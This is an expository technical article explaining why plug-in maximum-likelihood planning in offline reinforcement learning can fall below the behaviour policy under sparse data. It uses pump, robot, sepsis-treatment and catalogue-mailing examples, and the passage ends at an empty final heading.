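# Why maximum-likelihood model-based offline reinforcement learning can fall below the behaviour policy when data are sparse

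## Planning on a model counted from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. Usually the learner acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed log of decisions that someone or something else made, together with their results, and must use it to find a better way of deciding. The most direct method is to count what happened, build the most likely model of the environment from the counts, and compute the best plan in that model. The plan is hard to beat if the model is accurate, but where the log holds little data the model can be badly wrong, and the plan can then do worse in the real environment than the logged decisions.

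### The decision problem and its standard of comparison

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process M. It consists of states, which are the situations the system can be in, and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a) and brings a reward with average R(s,a). Both depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t, so later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. The performance of the policy, ρ(π, M), is its value in the starting state of M.

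Take a factory pump that is either working or broken. A working pump can run at normal speed, for a reward of 1 per step, or at high speed, for a reward of 2. Normal speed carries a 10% chance of a breakdown at each step, high speed a 50% chance. A broken pump allows only one action, repair, which costs 4 and always works. With γ = 0.9 and a working pump at the start, the value v of always running at normal speed satisfies

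v = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9v + 0.1 × (−4 + 0.9v)],

which gives v ≈ 5.87. Always running at high speed is worth only 1.38, because the repairs eat up the extra output. Suppose the operators choose normal speed 98% of the time and high speed 2% of the time. Their policy is worth 5.75, slightly less than the best one.

The operators' policy, which produced the log, is the behaviour policy, and many papers call it the baseline. *Batch reinforcement learning and fitted Q iteration* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) describes the aim of the offline learner as finding a near-optimal policy or, at the very least, a better one, which requires a policy to compare against. The behaviour policy is the natural choice because it is usually what would keep running if nobody changed anything. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) considers a company, hospital or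 investor whose current strategy generated the data, and a manager who will not allow an untested replacement without some assurance about its performance. The optimal policy is less useful for comparison because nobody knows its value, whereas the behaviour policy's value can be estimated by averaging the returns in the log. This works even when no one can write the policy down, as in medicine, where people made the logged decisions.

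### The maximum-likelihood model

Let N(s,a) be the number of times the log contains action a taken in state s, and N(s,a,s′) the number of those times on which s′ came next. The maximum-likelihood model M̂, in the form that Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use, has

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a),

R̂(s,a) = the average of the rewards logged for (s,a).

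The observed transition frequencies are the maximum-likelihood estimate of P. The probability of the whole log is a product with one transition factor P(s′|s,a) for every logged step, multiplied by factors for the behaviour policy's choices and for the rewards, which do not involve P. Its logarithm therefore depends on P only through the sum of N(s,a,s′) log P(s′|s,a) over all transitions. This sum can be maximised separately for each state-action pair, by choosing probabilities p(s′) that add up to 1 and make Σ N(s,a,s′) log p(s′) as large as possible. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, the condition for a maximum is N(s,a,s′)/p(s′) = λ. Since the probabilities add up to 1, λ equals N(s,a), so p(s′) = N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a), which is the observed frequency. The course note *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2008) uses a Lagrange multiplier in the same way for chains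 without actions. The average observed reward is the maximum-likelihood estimate if the reward noise is Gaussian, but not for every other kind of noise.

A log of 112 steps from the pump might look like this.

| State and action | Real chance that the pump works next | Count N(s,a) | Times the pump worked next | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, normal speed | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
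| Working, high speed | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Broken, repair | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

The estimate for high speed is wrong, but there is no mistake in the arithmetic. If p is the chance that the pump survives a step at high speed, the likelihood of two survivals is p², and p = 1 maximises it. The true value, p = 0.5, makes the same observation only four times less likely. "Most likely" can therefore mean "barely more likely than something quite different", and the model keeps no record of which of its entries are of that kind. (For a pair with a count of zero the formula reads 0/0, and the programmer has to supply some convention.)

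### From counts to a deployed policy

Plug-in planning treats M̂ as the truth. The first two steps are the counting and the division above. The third is dynamic programming. In the version known as value iteration, the computer keeps a table Q(s,a) of estimated values for taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It starts from zero, say, and repeatedly replaces every entry by

R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

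where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the table settles on the optimal values for M̂. The planned policy π̂ takes the action with the largest entry in each state. The last step is to deploy it.

For the pump, the entry for high speed rises from 2 to 3.8 to 5.42 and approaches 20, the value of earning 2 at every step with no breakdowns. The entry for normal speed ends at 18.46, so the planned policy runs the pump at high speed whenever the pump is working. In the real factory, that policy is worth 1.38, while the operators' policy is worth 5.75.

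Petrik and colleagues call this method solving the simulator. In control theory and much of the reinforcement learning literature it is called certainty equivalence because, as *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) explains, the agent computes the same behaviour as it would if it were certain that the model was correct. That paper studies a learner that can request samples of any state-action pair, so its model approaches the truth as the data grow. An offline learner cannot choose which pairs are sampled. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* objects that the method draws an arbitrary line between learning and acting. In the offline setting, that line is not arbitrary, because the log is complete before learning begins.

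### Other methods that reach the same policy

Switching to a method that never builds an explicit model does not help in finite problems. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls the search for the best policy in M̂ "Basic RL" and notes that three procedures find that policy equally well: dynamic programming on the model, Q-learning with experience replay run to convergence, and fitted Q-iteration with a separate indicator for every state.

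Fitted Q-iteration is the easiest to check. In *Fitted Q-Iteration*, Jamieson describes each round as a least-squares regression. Every logged transition (s, a, r, s′) supplies a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), computed from the previous round's Q, and the new Q is the function that best fits these targets. If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, each entry is fitted independently, so the best fit for (s,a) is the average of its N(s,a) targets. The rewards average to R̂(s,a) and each next state appears with frequency P̂(s′|s,a), so the average target is R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′). One round of regression is therefore one sweep of value iteration on M̂, even though the program never explicitly computes transition probabilities. Laroche and colleagues carry out this averaging in an appendix for their own corrected algorithm, and the result for ordinary fitted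 Q-iteration follows when the correction applies to no pair.

Q-learning instead works through single transitions, moving Q(s,a) a small distance towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′) after each one. Experience replay draws these transitions at random from storage. When a draw lands on (s,a), the stored next state is s′ with probability N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a), so replaying the log amounts to interacting with M̂. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) shows that the random error in an update has mean zero when the transition comes from the real environment, but not when it is replayed, because the expected replayed update follows the stored averages rather than the true ones. The paper still proves convergence to the true optimal values, but only for a learner that keeps collecting fresh experience at a sufficient rate, and its bound on the time required grows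 as the share of fresh steps falls. Offline, that share is zero, so the guarantee does not apply, and more replay brings the Q-table closer to the optimal values of M̂, which reflect the errors in its estimates.

The equivalence holds only for tabular methods that run until they converge and treat pairs missing from the log in the same way. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) observe that a model produces the same updates as replay if it matches the logged transitions perfectly and the learner queries it only at logged states. They add that the exact equivalences known for linear prediction do not extend straightforwardly to nonlinear functions or to control (choosing actions). With a neural network, the averaging argument fails because changing the estimate for one pair shifts the estimates for others.

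Evaluating a fixed policy runs into the same errors as searching for a better one. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) expresses the value estimated from a batch of data as a formula in the observed frequencies, and attributes the estimate's inaccuracy to sampling error in those frequencies. Planning adds a choice among policies based on these inaccurate values.

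### What counts as a failure

Write β for the behaviour policy and M for the real environment. Plug-in planning fails against the behaviour policy when

ρ(π̂, M) < ρ(β, M).

Both sides refer to the real environment. In the model, π̂ can never score below β, because planning picks the best policy in M̂ and β is one of the candidates. In the pump example, the planned policy scores 20 in the model and the operators' policy scores about 6.1. Checking the new policy only in the model therefore cannot reveal that it is worse than β in the real environment.

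The planned policy depends on which log the behaviour policy happens to produce, so it can fall below the behaviour policy on average over all possible logs, or only with a particular log. The pump example shows both. Assume for simplicity that the estimates for normal speed and repair are exact. With two trials at high speed, a quarter of logs contain no breakdown in those trials and lead to the bad policy, worth 1.38. The rest lead to the best policy, worth 5.87. The average is 4.75, well below the behaviour policy's 5.75. With fifty trials, the planner chooses the bad policy only if at least 33 of them pass without a breakdown, which happens in about 1.6% of logs. The average is then 5.80, slightly above the behaviour policy, but those 1.6% of logs still lead to a policy worth 1.38.

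A researcher comparing algorithms can generate thousands of logs and report the mean performance, but a hospital has only one log, so it also needs to consider how badly a policy learned from that log could perform. Laroche and colleagues argue that bad cases matter when a policy runs on many devices that nobody can quickly patch, or when its results take years to appear, as in crop management. They therefore report both the mean and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average performance over the worst 1% of repeated runs. In their small gridworld, plug-in planning beats the behaviour policy on the mean but can fall below it on the 1%-CVaR.

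Safe policy improvement turns this concern into a requirement. In the form that Simão and colleagues use, a method that produces a policy π must satisfy

Pr[ ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(β, M) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate and δ the accepted probability of exceeding it. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use practically the same condition. Petrik and colleagues have a stricter one, with no margin, which they derive from known limits on the model's error. Authors also differ on what is random. The probability can range over the logs that a fixed environment might produce, or, as in the criterion from which Laroche and colleagues start, over the environments that remain plausible given one fixed log. On any of these readings, returning the behaviour policy unchanged is safe, so the requirement is only interesting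 for a method that also tries to improve. Plug-in planning does try, but Petrik and colleagues note that nothing guarantees its result is safe.

### Sparse data in a large log

The total length of a log is a poor guide to whether plug-in planning can rely on it, because the model estimates a separate set of frequencies for each state-action pair. Reliability depends on the individual counts N(s,a), each roughly the number of visits to s multiplied by the probability that the behaviour policy takes a there. If a state comes up once in a thousand steps and the behaviour policy takes some action there once in a thousand visits, a log of a million steps will contain that pair about once, though it may contain other pairs hundreds of thousands of times.

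Good behaviour policies make this worse in at least one respect, because the more consistently a policy takes the action it favours, the less data its log contains about the alternatives. The gridworld of Laroche and colleagues has 25 states and 4 actions, which gives only 100 state-action pairs. Even in logs of as many as 10,000 trajectories, each running from start to goal, some pairs occur only once or twice because the behaviour policy almost never takes those actions. According to Simão and colleagues, the smallest count in the log is almost always zero, even on very small tasks.

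## State-action pairs that the log never contains

A count of zero takes surprisingly little bad luck. If a state-action pair comes up with probability p at each of n independent draws, the chance that it never comes up is

(1 − p)^n.

If the behaviour policy takes an action in a state with probability p, the probability that the action is still missing from the log after n visits to that state is (1 − p)^n. For an action taken 1% of the time, this is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 after 100 visits. It falls below 5% after 299 visits and below 1% after 459. For small p, the formula is close to e^(−np), so a 95% chance of seeing the pair at least once requires about 3/p visits.

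Steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so we count each trajectory as one draw, which is simpler, and let p be the probability that a trajectory contains the pair. If 1% of trajectories reach a certain state, and the behaviour policy takes a certain action there 1% of the time, then p is about 0.0001. A log of 10,000 trajectories would then have a 37% chance of not containing the pair.

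The planner compares all the pairs, so the number of missing pairs matters more than whether any particular pair is missing. Take a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, and a behaviour policy that takes its favourite action in each state 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. After 100 visits to every state, the log lacks about 27 of the 75 unfavoured pairs on average. After 500 visits to every state, it lacks 0.5 on average, but there is still a 39% chance that at least one is missing.

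Because of gaps like these, the smallest state-action count is almost always zero, a finding that Simão and colleagues credit to the experiments of Laroche and colleagues. It matters to them because a known error bound for plug-in planning shrinks as the square root of that count grows, so a single missing pair makes the bound useless.

### Why good behaviour policies leave the most gaps

A policy that picks uniformly among four actions has a probability of 0.75^20 ≈ 0.003 of never taking a given action in 20 visits to a state. After 20 visits to every state, an average of 0.3 of the 100 pairs are missing, fewer than the 97% policy leaves after 500 visits per state. A deterministic policy leaves 75 pairs missing however long it runs. Good policies tend to be close to deterministic, because every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. They also take direct routes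 to the reward, so they rarely enter states off those routes and collect little data there about any action.

A competent operator avoids an action for a reason, so the actions missing from the log are likely to be worse than those it contains. Laroche and colleagues mention this bias when they replace their gridworld logs with logs from a uniformly random policy, while still measuring success against the original, much better behaviour policy. With random logs, plug-in planning is safe with 100 or more trajectories. With logs from the original policy, it sometimes falls below that policy even when the log is very large. A worse policy can therefore produce a more useful log, but few hospitals or factories would agree to run one just to collect data.

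### Zero divided by zero

A state-action pair that never appears in the log has zero counts, so its transition probabilities have no effect on the log-likelihood. A distribution that leads straight to the goal fits the log as well as one that leads straight to disaster. Many models therefore maximise the likelihood, and a program that returns only one selects it by some criterion other than likelihood.

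A programmer can make this choice without noticing. In Q-learning with experience replay, no update ever touches the entry of an unvisited pair, so the number that stood in the table at the start stays there for good. Starting the table at zero is therefore a convention about the unknown. The main options are these:

- **All-zero row.** Every next state gets probability 0 and the reward is 0. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the model behaves as if the process simply stopped. The pair is worth 0.
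- **Uniform next state.** Every state is equally likely to follow. The pair is worth γ times the average value of all states.
- **Self-loop.** The action leaves the system where it is. The pair is worth γ times the value of its own state.
- **Highest possible value.** The pair is worth V_max, an upper limit on the size of any return, such as R_max/(1 − γ) if no reward exceeds R_max in size.
- **Lowest possible value.** The pair is worth −V_max.

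Published definitions of the maximum-likelihood model differ on unvisited pairs, and the one that Simão and colleagues give leaves their transition probabilities unspecified. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the observed frequency by an indicator that is 1 for a positive count and 0 otherwise, which produces an all-zero row. They assume the rewards are known, so the value of an unvisited pair is only its immediate reward. Unsafe states in their benchmarks carry negative rewards, and the all-zero row omits any that would come later. That would be a serious problem for plain plug-in planning, but their main algorithm copies the behaviour policy wherever counts are low.

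In a proof, Laroche and colleagues set undefined transitions and rewards to 0, which is harmless because the policies in question cannot choose those state-action pairs. In the same paper's experiments with plug-in planning, which can choose any pair, they fill in extreme values instead.

### How the sign of the rewards changes the plan

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a junction, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. The behaviour policy always takes the main road, which needs ten steps. That route is worth

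−(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95^9) ≈ −8.0.

The junction also has a side road that never appears in the log. It leads into a 100-step detour worth about −19.9, with no further choices. An all-zero row gives the side road an estimated value of 0. Since 0 is more than −8.0, the planner sends the robot down the side road, and the new policy does far worse than the old one. More data from the same behaviour policy would not help, because that policy never takes the side road.

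If the roads stay the same but the rewards change to +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, the main road is worth 0.95^9 ≈ 0.63 and the detour about 0.006. The side road's estimated value is still 0, but that is now the lowest value available, so the robot stays on the main road.

The table gives the apparent value of the side road under each convention, assuming that an unvisited pair gets an estimated reward of 0, no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the model contains only the eleven logged states (ten on the main road and the goal).

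| Convention for the side road | Reward −1 per step (main road −8.0) | Reward +1 at the goal (main road 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero row | 0, taken | 0, avoided |
| Uniform next state | −3.7, taken | 0.70, taken |
| Self-loop | 0, taken | 0.60, avoided |
| Highest possible value | 20, taken | 20, taken |
| Lowest possible value | −20, avoided | −20, avoided |
| *Real value* | *−19.9* | *0.006* |

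Zero is the highest possible return when every reward is negative and the lowest when every reward is positive. The same all-zero row is therefore optimistic in the first problem and pessimistic in the second. A self-loop with zero reward has the same flaw, because its return is also zero. If the programmer knows the step penalty and uses self-loops only to fill in the missing transitions, taking the side road amounts to wasting one step before taking the main road. It is then worth −1 + 0.95 × (−8.0) ≈ −8.6, and the robot avoids it. The uniform next state fails in both problems because it acts as a free jump to an average state, and the average logged state is closer to the goal than the junction is.

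Subtracting the same constant from every reward can change the planner's choice when the log lacks a state-action pair. In the factory pump example, with its discount factor of 0.9, suppose that the operators never try high speed. Normal speed is worth 5.87, and an all-zero row makes high speed look worth 0, so the planner correctly chooses normal speed. Charging a rent of 3 per step, whatever the operators do, lowers the true value of every policy by exactly 30 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The estimate for normal speed falls to −24.1, but the estimate for high speed stays at 0, so the planner switches to high speed, whose true value is −28.6.

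### Optimistic and pessimistic filling

Laroche and colleagues tried starting the Q-table at V_max and at −V_max in their benchmarks. They report that the optimistic version gave "awful performances" because the policy imprudently tried every unknown pair, but they give no figures for it. All their published results for plug-in planning use the pessimistic version.

Optimism is a reasonable strategy for a learner that can act and observe the results. If an unknown action turns out badly, the learner lowers its estimate and tries something else, so each mistake does little harm and provides information. An offline learner makes the same choice but gets no correction, so its policy takes the unknown action on every visit to the state for as long as it is deployed.

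In the gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, filling the missing entries with zeros would have given the same plan as filling them with −V_max. The only reward is +1 at the goal, and every logged trajectory reaches the goal. Each visited state therefore has at least one logged action whose estimated value is positive, and so greater than both 0 and −V_max. A programmer who tested an all-zero row only on this task would see no error, and might then use it in a task with step costs, where it can cause one.

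Their choice also affects how to interpret the results. Since the pessimistic version never prefers an unvisited pair to a logged one, the losses they report for plug-in planning can't come from choosing unvisited pairs, and they point to pairs seen only once or twice. Filling in the unvisited pairs carelessly will probably produce larger losses than the published ones.

Pessimistic filling also has drawbacks. If the side road had been a shortcut, the robot would never have found it, though it would have done no worse than before. The planned policy can do worse than the behaviour policy when the log happens to omit a good action that the behaviour policy sometimes takes. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a good action half the time in some state and a bad one otherwise. If the log contains three visits to that state, there is a 1/8 chance that all three show the bad action, and the planned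 policy then takes the bad action every time.

States where the log ends also cause a problem. No action there has a positive count, so the state's value is −V_max, which lowers the value of every logged action that leads to it. With V_max = 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, a 1% chance of entering such a state lowers an action's value by 0.19. In the second delivery problem, where the main road has a value of 0.63, that is enough to distort a comparison between two ordinary logged routes.

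### A hospital log: the AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes a system that learns doses from hospital records by counting transitions to build a model, then planning with that model. The study estimates that the learned policy has a higher average value than the clinicians' own, and reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

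The records cover 17,083 intensive-care patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the developers split each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. Each of the two treatments has five dose levels, which makes 25 possible actions and 18,750 state-action pairs. At about 14 blocks per patient, the log holds about 240,000 decisions before the developers set any aside for testing. If clinicians spread their choices evenly, there would be about 13 decisions per pair, but their choices are uneven.

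The developers excluded transitions seen fewer than five times and let the planner choose only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. Without these restrictions, an all-zero row would have given an untried treatment a value of 0. Survival earned +100 and death −100, so that value corresponds to roughly an even chance of survival. This would have been dangerous for the sickest patients, because their logged treatments mostly ended in death and any untried combination of doses would have looked better than everything the doctors had done.

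Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend the restriction as a safety measure in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, they had taken it 5% of the time or less. An average state has about 320 logged decisions, so 5% is about 16 decisions. The restriction rules out untried treatments, but some recommendations are still based on very few patients.

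The group also checked the model by simulating patients under the clinicians' own policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The agreement suggests that the code works, but nearly all the state-action pairs visited in such a simulation are well sampled. A model built from the observed frequencies should reproduce the average outcome of the policy that generated them, even if its estimates for rare treatments are badly wrong.

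One of the critics' objections was that, in most of their runs, a policy that gives no drugs outscored the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues blame the scoring method, weighted importance sampling. It scores a policy on the logged patients whose treatment matched it, so the no-drug policy is scored on patients who needed no drugs, the healthiest ones. They deny that their own policy benefits in the same way, since it gives more vasopressors than the clinicians did. They also object that the critics used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. These points about the critics' experiment are fair, but Komorowski and colleagues concede that little can be inferred where the new policy and the clinicians differ. State-action pairs missing from the log limit the evaluation as well as the planner, and only a prospective trial, which the group says the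 system needs before clinical use, could provide the missing data.

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) rebuilt the model as a public test problem for learning algorithms. Much standard software allows every action in every state, so they had to decide what an excluded action should do. Their rewards are 1 for survival and 0 for death, so an all-zero row would mean certain death, whereas on the 2018 scale it would have meant even odds. They decided against sending excluded actions to the death state, because learning curves would then mostly measure how fast an algorithm learns to avoid those actions. Instead, an excluded action behaves like a random pick among the actions permitted in that state. Its value is therefore an average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them, so the planner has no reason to prefer it, whatever the sign or scale of the rewards.

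This way of filling in the missing pairs still overrates reckless policies. In the finished model, choosing among all 25 actions at random gives a survival rate of 78%, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. The model in effect treats a dose the doctors hardly ever gave as about as good as the average among doses they gave often. That is acceptable in a test problem, but Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide treatment.

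Choudhary and colleagues also raised the threshold for permitting an action from 5 occurrences to 20. With the threshold at 5, the best policy in the model saves 96% of patients, compared with 77% in the data, and they call that rate unreasonably high. With the threshold at 20, it saves 88%. Neither version lets a planner choose a state-action pair that is missing from the log, so untried treatments cannot explain the 96%. They suspect the cause is treatments that appear only a few times in the log and happened to turn out well.

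## Pairs seen once or twice, and the selection of lucky errors

A planner that never chooses an unvisited pair can still perform worse than the behaviour policy. Rare pairs, such as the treatments that probably inflated survival in the ICU-Sepsis model, appear in the log too few times for a reliable estimate. Their estimated outcomes depend largely on chance, and a planner that maximises estimated value tends to choose the pairs whose estimates are too high by chance.

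### A model built on one observation

Suppose the log contains a pair (s,a) exactly once, and the next state was s′. The model uses observed frequencies as probabilities, so it assigns probability 1 to s′ and 0 to every other next state. With two observations, each next state's estimated probability can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. In general, N observations can give a positive probability to at most N next states.

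An outcome with real probability q is missing from a model built on N observations of a state-action pair with probability (1 − q)^N. A breakdown that follows an action 10% of the time is therefore missing from 90% of models built on one observation of that action, 59% of those built on five and 12% of those built on twenty. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) explicitly treats every transition absent from the data as impossible, and notes that this adds a bias which its formulas leave out. This does little harm in the paper's application, where each transition that occurs was observed about 1,400 times on average. When a pair has been seen only once, the same convention removes every real outcome except the one that happened.

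The gridworld of Laroche and colleagues shows what can go wrong. An agent there moves in the direction it requests 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. Take a cell from which a step up reaches the goal. The behaviour policy nearly always requests "up", and suppose the log contains each of the other three actions once. "Down" reaches the goal if the agent slips backwards, which has a 5% chance, and "left" and "right" reach it if the agent slips to the correct side, which has a 10% chance each. The probability that at least one of these three trials ended at the goal is

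1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23.

In almost a quarter of such logs, then, the model predicts that a wrong action will always reach the goal, while its estimate of the right action's success rate is close to the true 75%, so the planner chooses the wrong action.

The frequencies themselves are unbiased. Averaged over all the logs that could have arisen, the estimated chance that "down" reaches the goal is exactly 5%. But after one trial, the estimate from any single log can only be 0 or 1.

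### How fast the error shrinks

The usual measure of error for a whole row of transition probabilities is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and the estimated probability of each next state. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they have no next state in common. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, use the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state-action pair in the log satisfies

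Σ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ √[ (2 / N(s,a)) × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and log is the natural logarithm.

The bound follows from a short argument. For any set B of next states, compare the real probability P(B) that the next state is in B with the observed frequency P̂(B). The L1 distance equals twice the largest value of P̂(B) − P(B) over all sets B. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of N independent draws can stray from its mean, and it gives a probability of at most e^(−Nε²/2) that a particular set is overrated by ε/2 or more. There are 2^|S| sets, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most

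2^|S| × e^(−Nε²/2).

Setting this equal to δ/(2|S||A|) and solving for ε gives the bound. Dividing δ by |S||A| makes the bound hold for all pairs at once, and the extra factor of 2 leaves half of δ for a matching bound on the rewards. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) quotes a slightly sharper inequality, in which the probability of a large error falls faster when one outcome is much more likely than the rest.

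For 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 7.2/√N, which gives 0.72 for a count of 100, 0.23 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. For a count of one it is 7.2, which is uninformative because an L1 distance cannot exceed 2. The bound first falls below 2 at a count of 13. Laroche and colleagues report that the largest error allowed by the bound was 2 in all their experiments, so the guarantee built on it was trivial.

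Typical errors are much smaller than the bound. For an action with two equally likely results, the average L1 distance after 100 trials is about 0.08, a ninth of the 0.72 above. The bound is loose partly because its term 2^|S| allows for any state to follow any action. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens it by rewriting each transition as a chain of two-way branches. The observations required per pair then grow with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas the older requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. No refinement can guarantee a small error from a single observation, however, because the estimate can be almost as wrong as possible. If an action succeeds 10% of the time and succeeded in its only trial, the L1 distance is |1 − 0.1| + |0 − 0.9| = 1.8.

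The bound also treats errors in either direction alike, so it does not reflect that the pairs a planner chooses will mostly have errors in their favour. It remains valid for those pairs because it covers every pair and every set of next states at once, but this coverage makes it wider. Nadjahi and colleagues use a similar expression without the 2^|S| for the value of the behaviour policy, which was fixed before anyone looked at the data.

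### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose a planner has to choose among several actions with real values v_i and estimated values v̂_i, and every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the real value on average over possible logs. Let j be the action with the highest estimate and b the action with the highest real value. Then

v̂_j − v_j ≥ v̂_j − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because v_b is at least as large as v_j, and the second because v̂_j is at least as large as v̂_b. Action b is the same in every log and its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages to zero over all possible logs. The left-hand side, the overestimate for the chosen action, therefore averages to at least zero. This average is strictly positive if errors ever push another action's estimate above that of b.

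Although each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen action j need not be, because j depends on the errors. An action with a lucky error is more likely to be chosen, while an action with an unlucky error drops out of the plan, so its error has no further effect.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives this proof. The name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), as a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), also notes. Their paper is about decision analysis, where a consultant estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

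In their examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all projects have the same real value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two projects, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Each added project increases the bias, but by less than the one before.

The bias shrinks if the projects differ in real value, because the best one is then chosen more often. It falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the three values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which they corrected in 2007.

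Errors that the candidates share do less damage. If two estimates always err by the same amount, choosing the higher one adds no bias. For example, two actions that lead to the same next state share any error in that state's estimated value. Errors in their own estimated transition frequencies and rewards still affect the choice between them, and these errors are largest for rare pairs.

An overrated project can still be the best choice. When all three projects have the same real value, any choice is equally good, even if the chosen project falls short of its estimate. When their values are one standard deviation apart, the project with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. But these examples assume that all the estimates are equally accurate. In a log from a competent behaviour policy, the estimate is precise for the good action and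 very imprecise for the bad ones. A good action worth 0.5 will have an estimate near 0.5, but a bad action worth 0.1 can show a success rate of 1 after a single trial. A planner that compares only the estimates ignores this difference in precision.

### The overestimate in a mail-order business

Mannor and colleagues make the same argument for Markov decision processes. In their simplest case, one state has two actions, both with an average reward of zero, and each action has n noisy samples. The larger of the two sample averages has a positive expected value, so a planner that picks the action with the larger average overestimates its reward. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the expected overestimate is about 0.56/√n.

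Mannor and colleagues then measured the effect on data from a women's clothing catalogue company. The data cover 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each recording one mailing date for one customer. The model sorts customers into 64 states by how recently they bought, how many items they had bought and the average price. The two actions are to mail a catalogue or not. They treated the model built from all the data as the truth and checked how well smaller samples reproduced it.

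For the company's own mailing policy, the estimates were accurate on average. The data were divided into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations, and each part gave an estimate of the policy's value, averaged over the 64 states. The mean of the 250 estimates was $28.65 per customer, against a true value of $28.54, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even for a fixed policy, the estimated value has some bias, because the value depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities. But the earlier *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) had concluded that this bias is usually much smaller than the random scatter, which was $0.97 here.

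Optimising the policy changed the result. When a policy was planned on a sample of about 1.6 million observations, its value estimated from that sample was too high by an average of 6.3% of the best policy's value of $33.59, or about $2.10 per customer. With a fifth of all the data, the overestimate was still 1.6%, and the planned policy's true value was 0.9% below that of the best policy.

Despite a shortfall of that size, the planned policy still performs much better than the company's existing policy. Even the sample of 1.6 million observations is far from sparse, with an average of more than 12,000 per state-action pair. The catalogue data therefore confirm that planning inflates estimated values, but the planned policy would fall below the behaviour policy only if the counts were much lower.

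Mannor and colleagues recommend holding back part of the data to evaluate the planned policy. The evaluation then excludes the lucky errors that led to the choice of policy, so it is free of the selection bias. They have no comparable remedy for the policy itself, which remains worse than the best one. Their method also assumes that every pair has a positive count. If a pair appears only once in the log, either the planning part or the evaluation part will have no data on it.

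### Eleven actions

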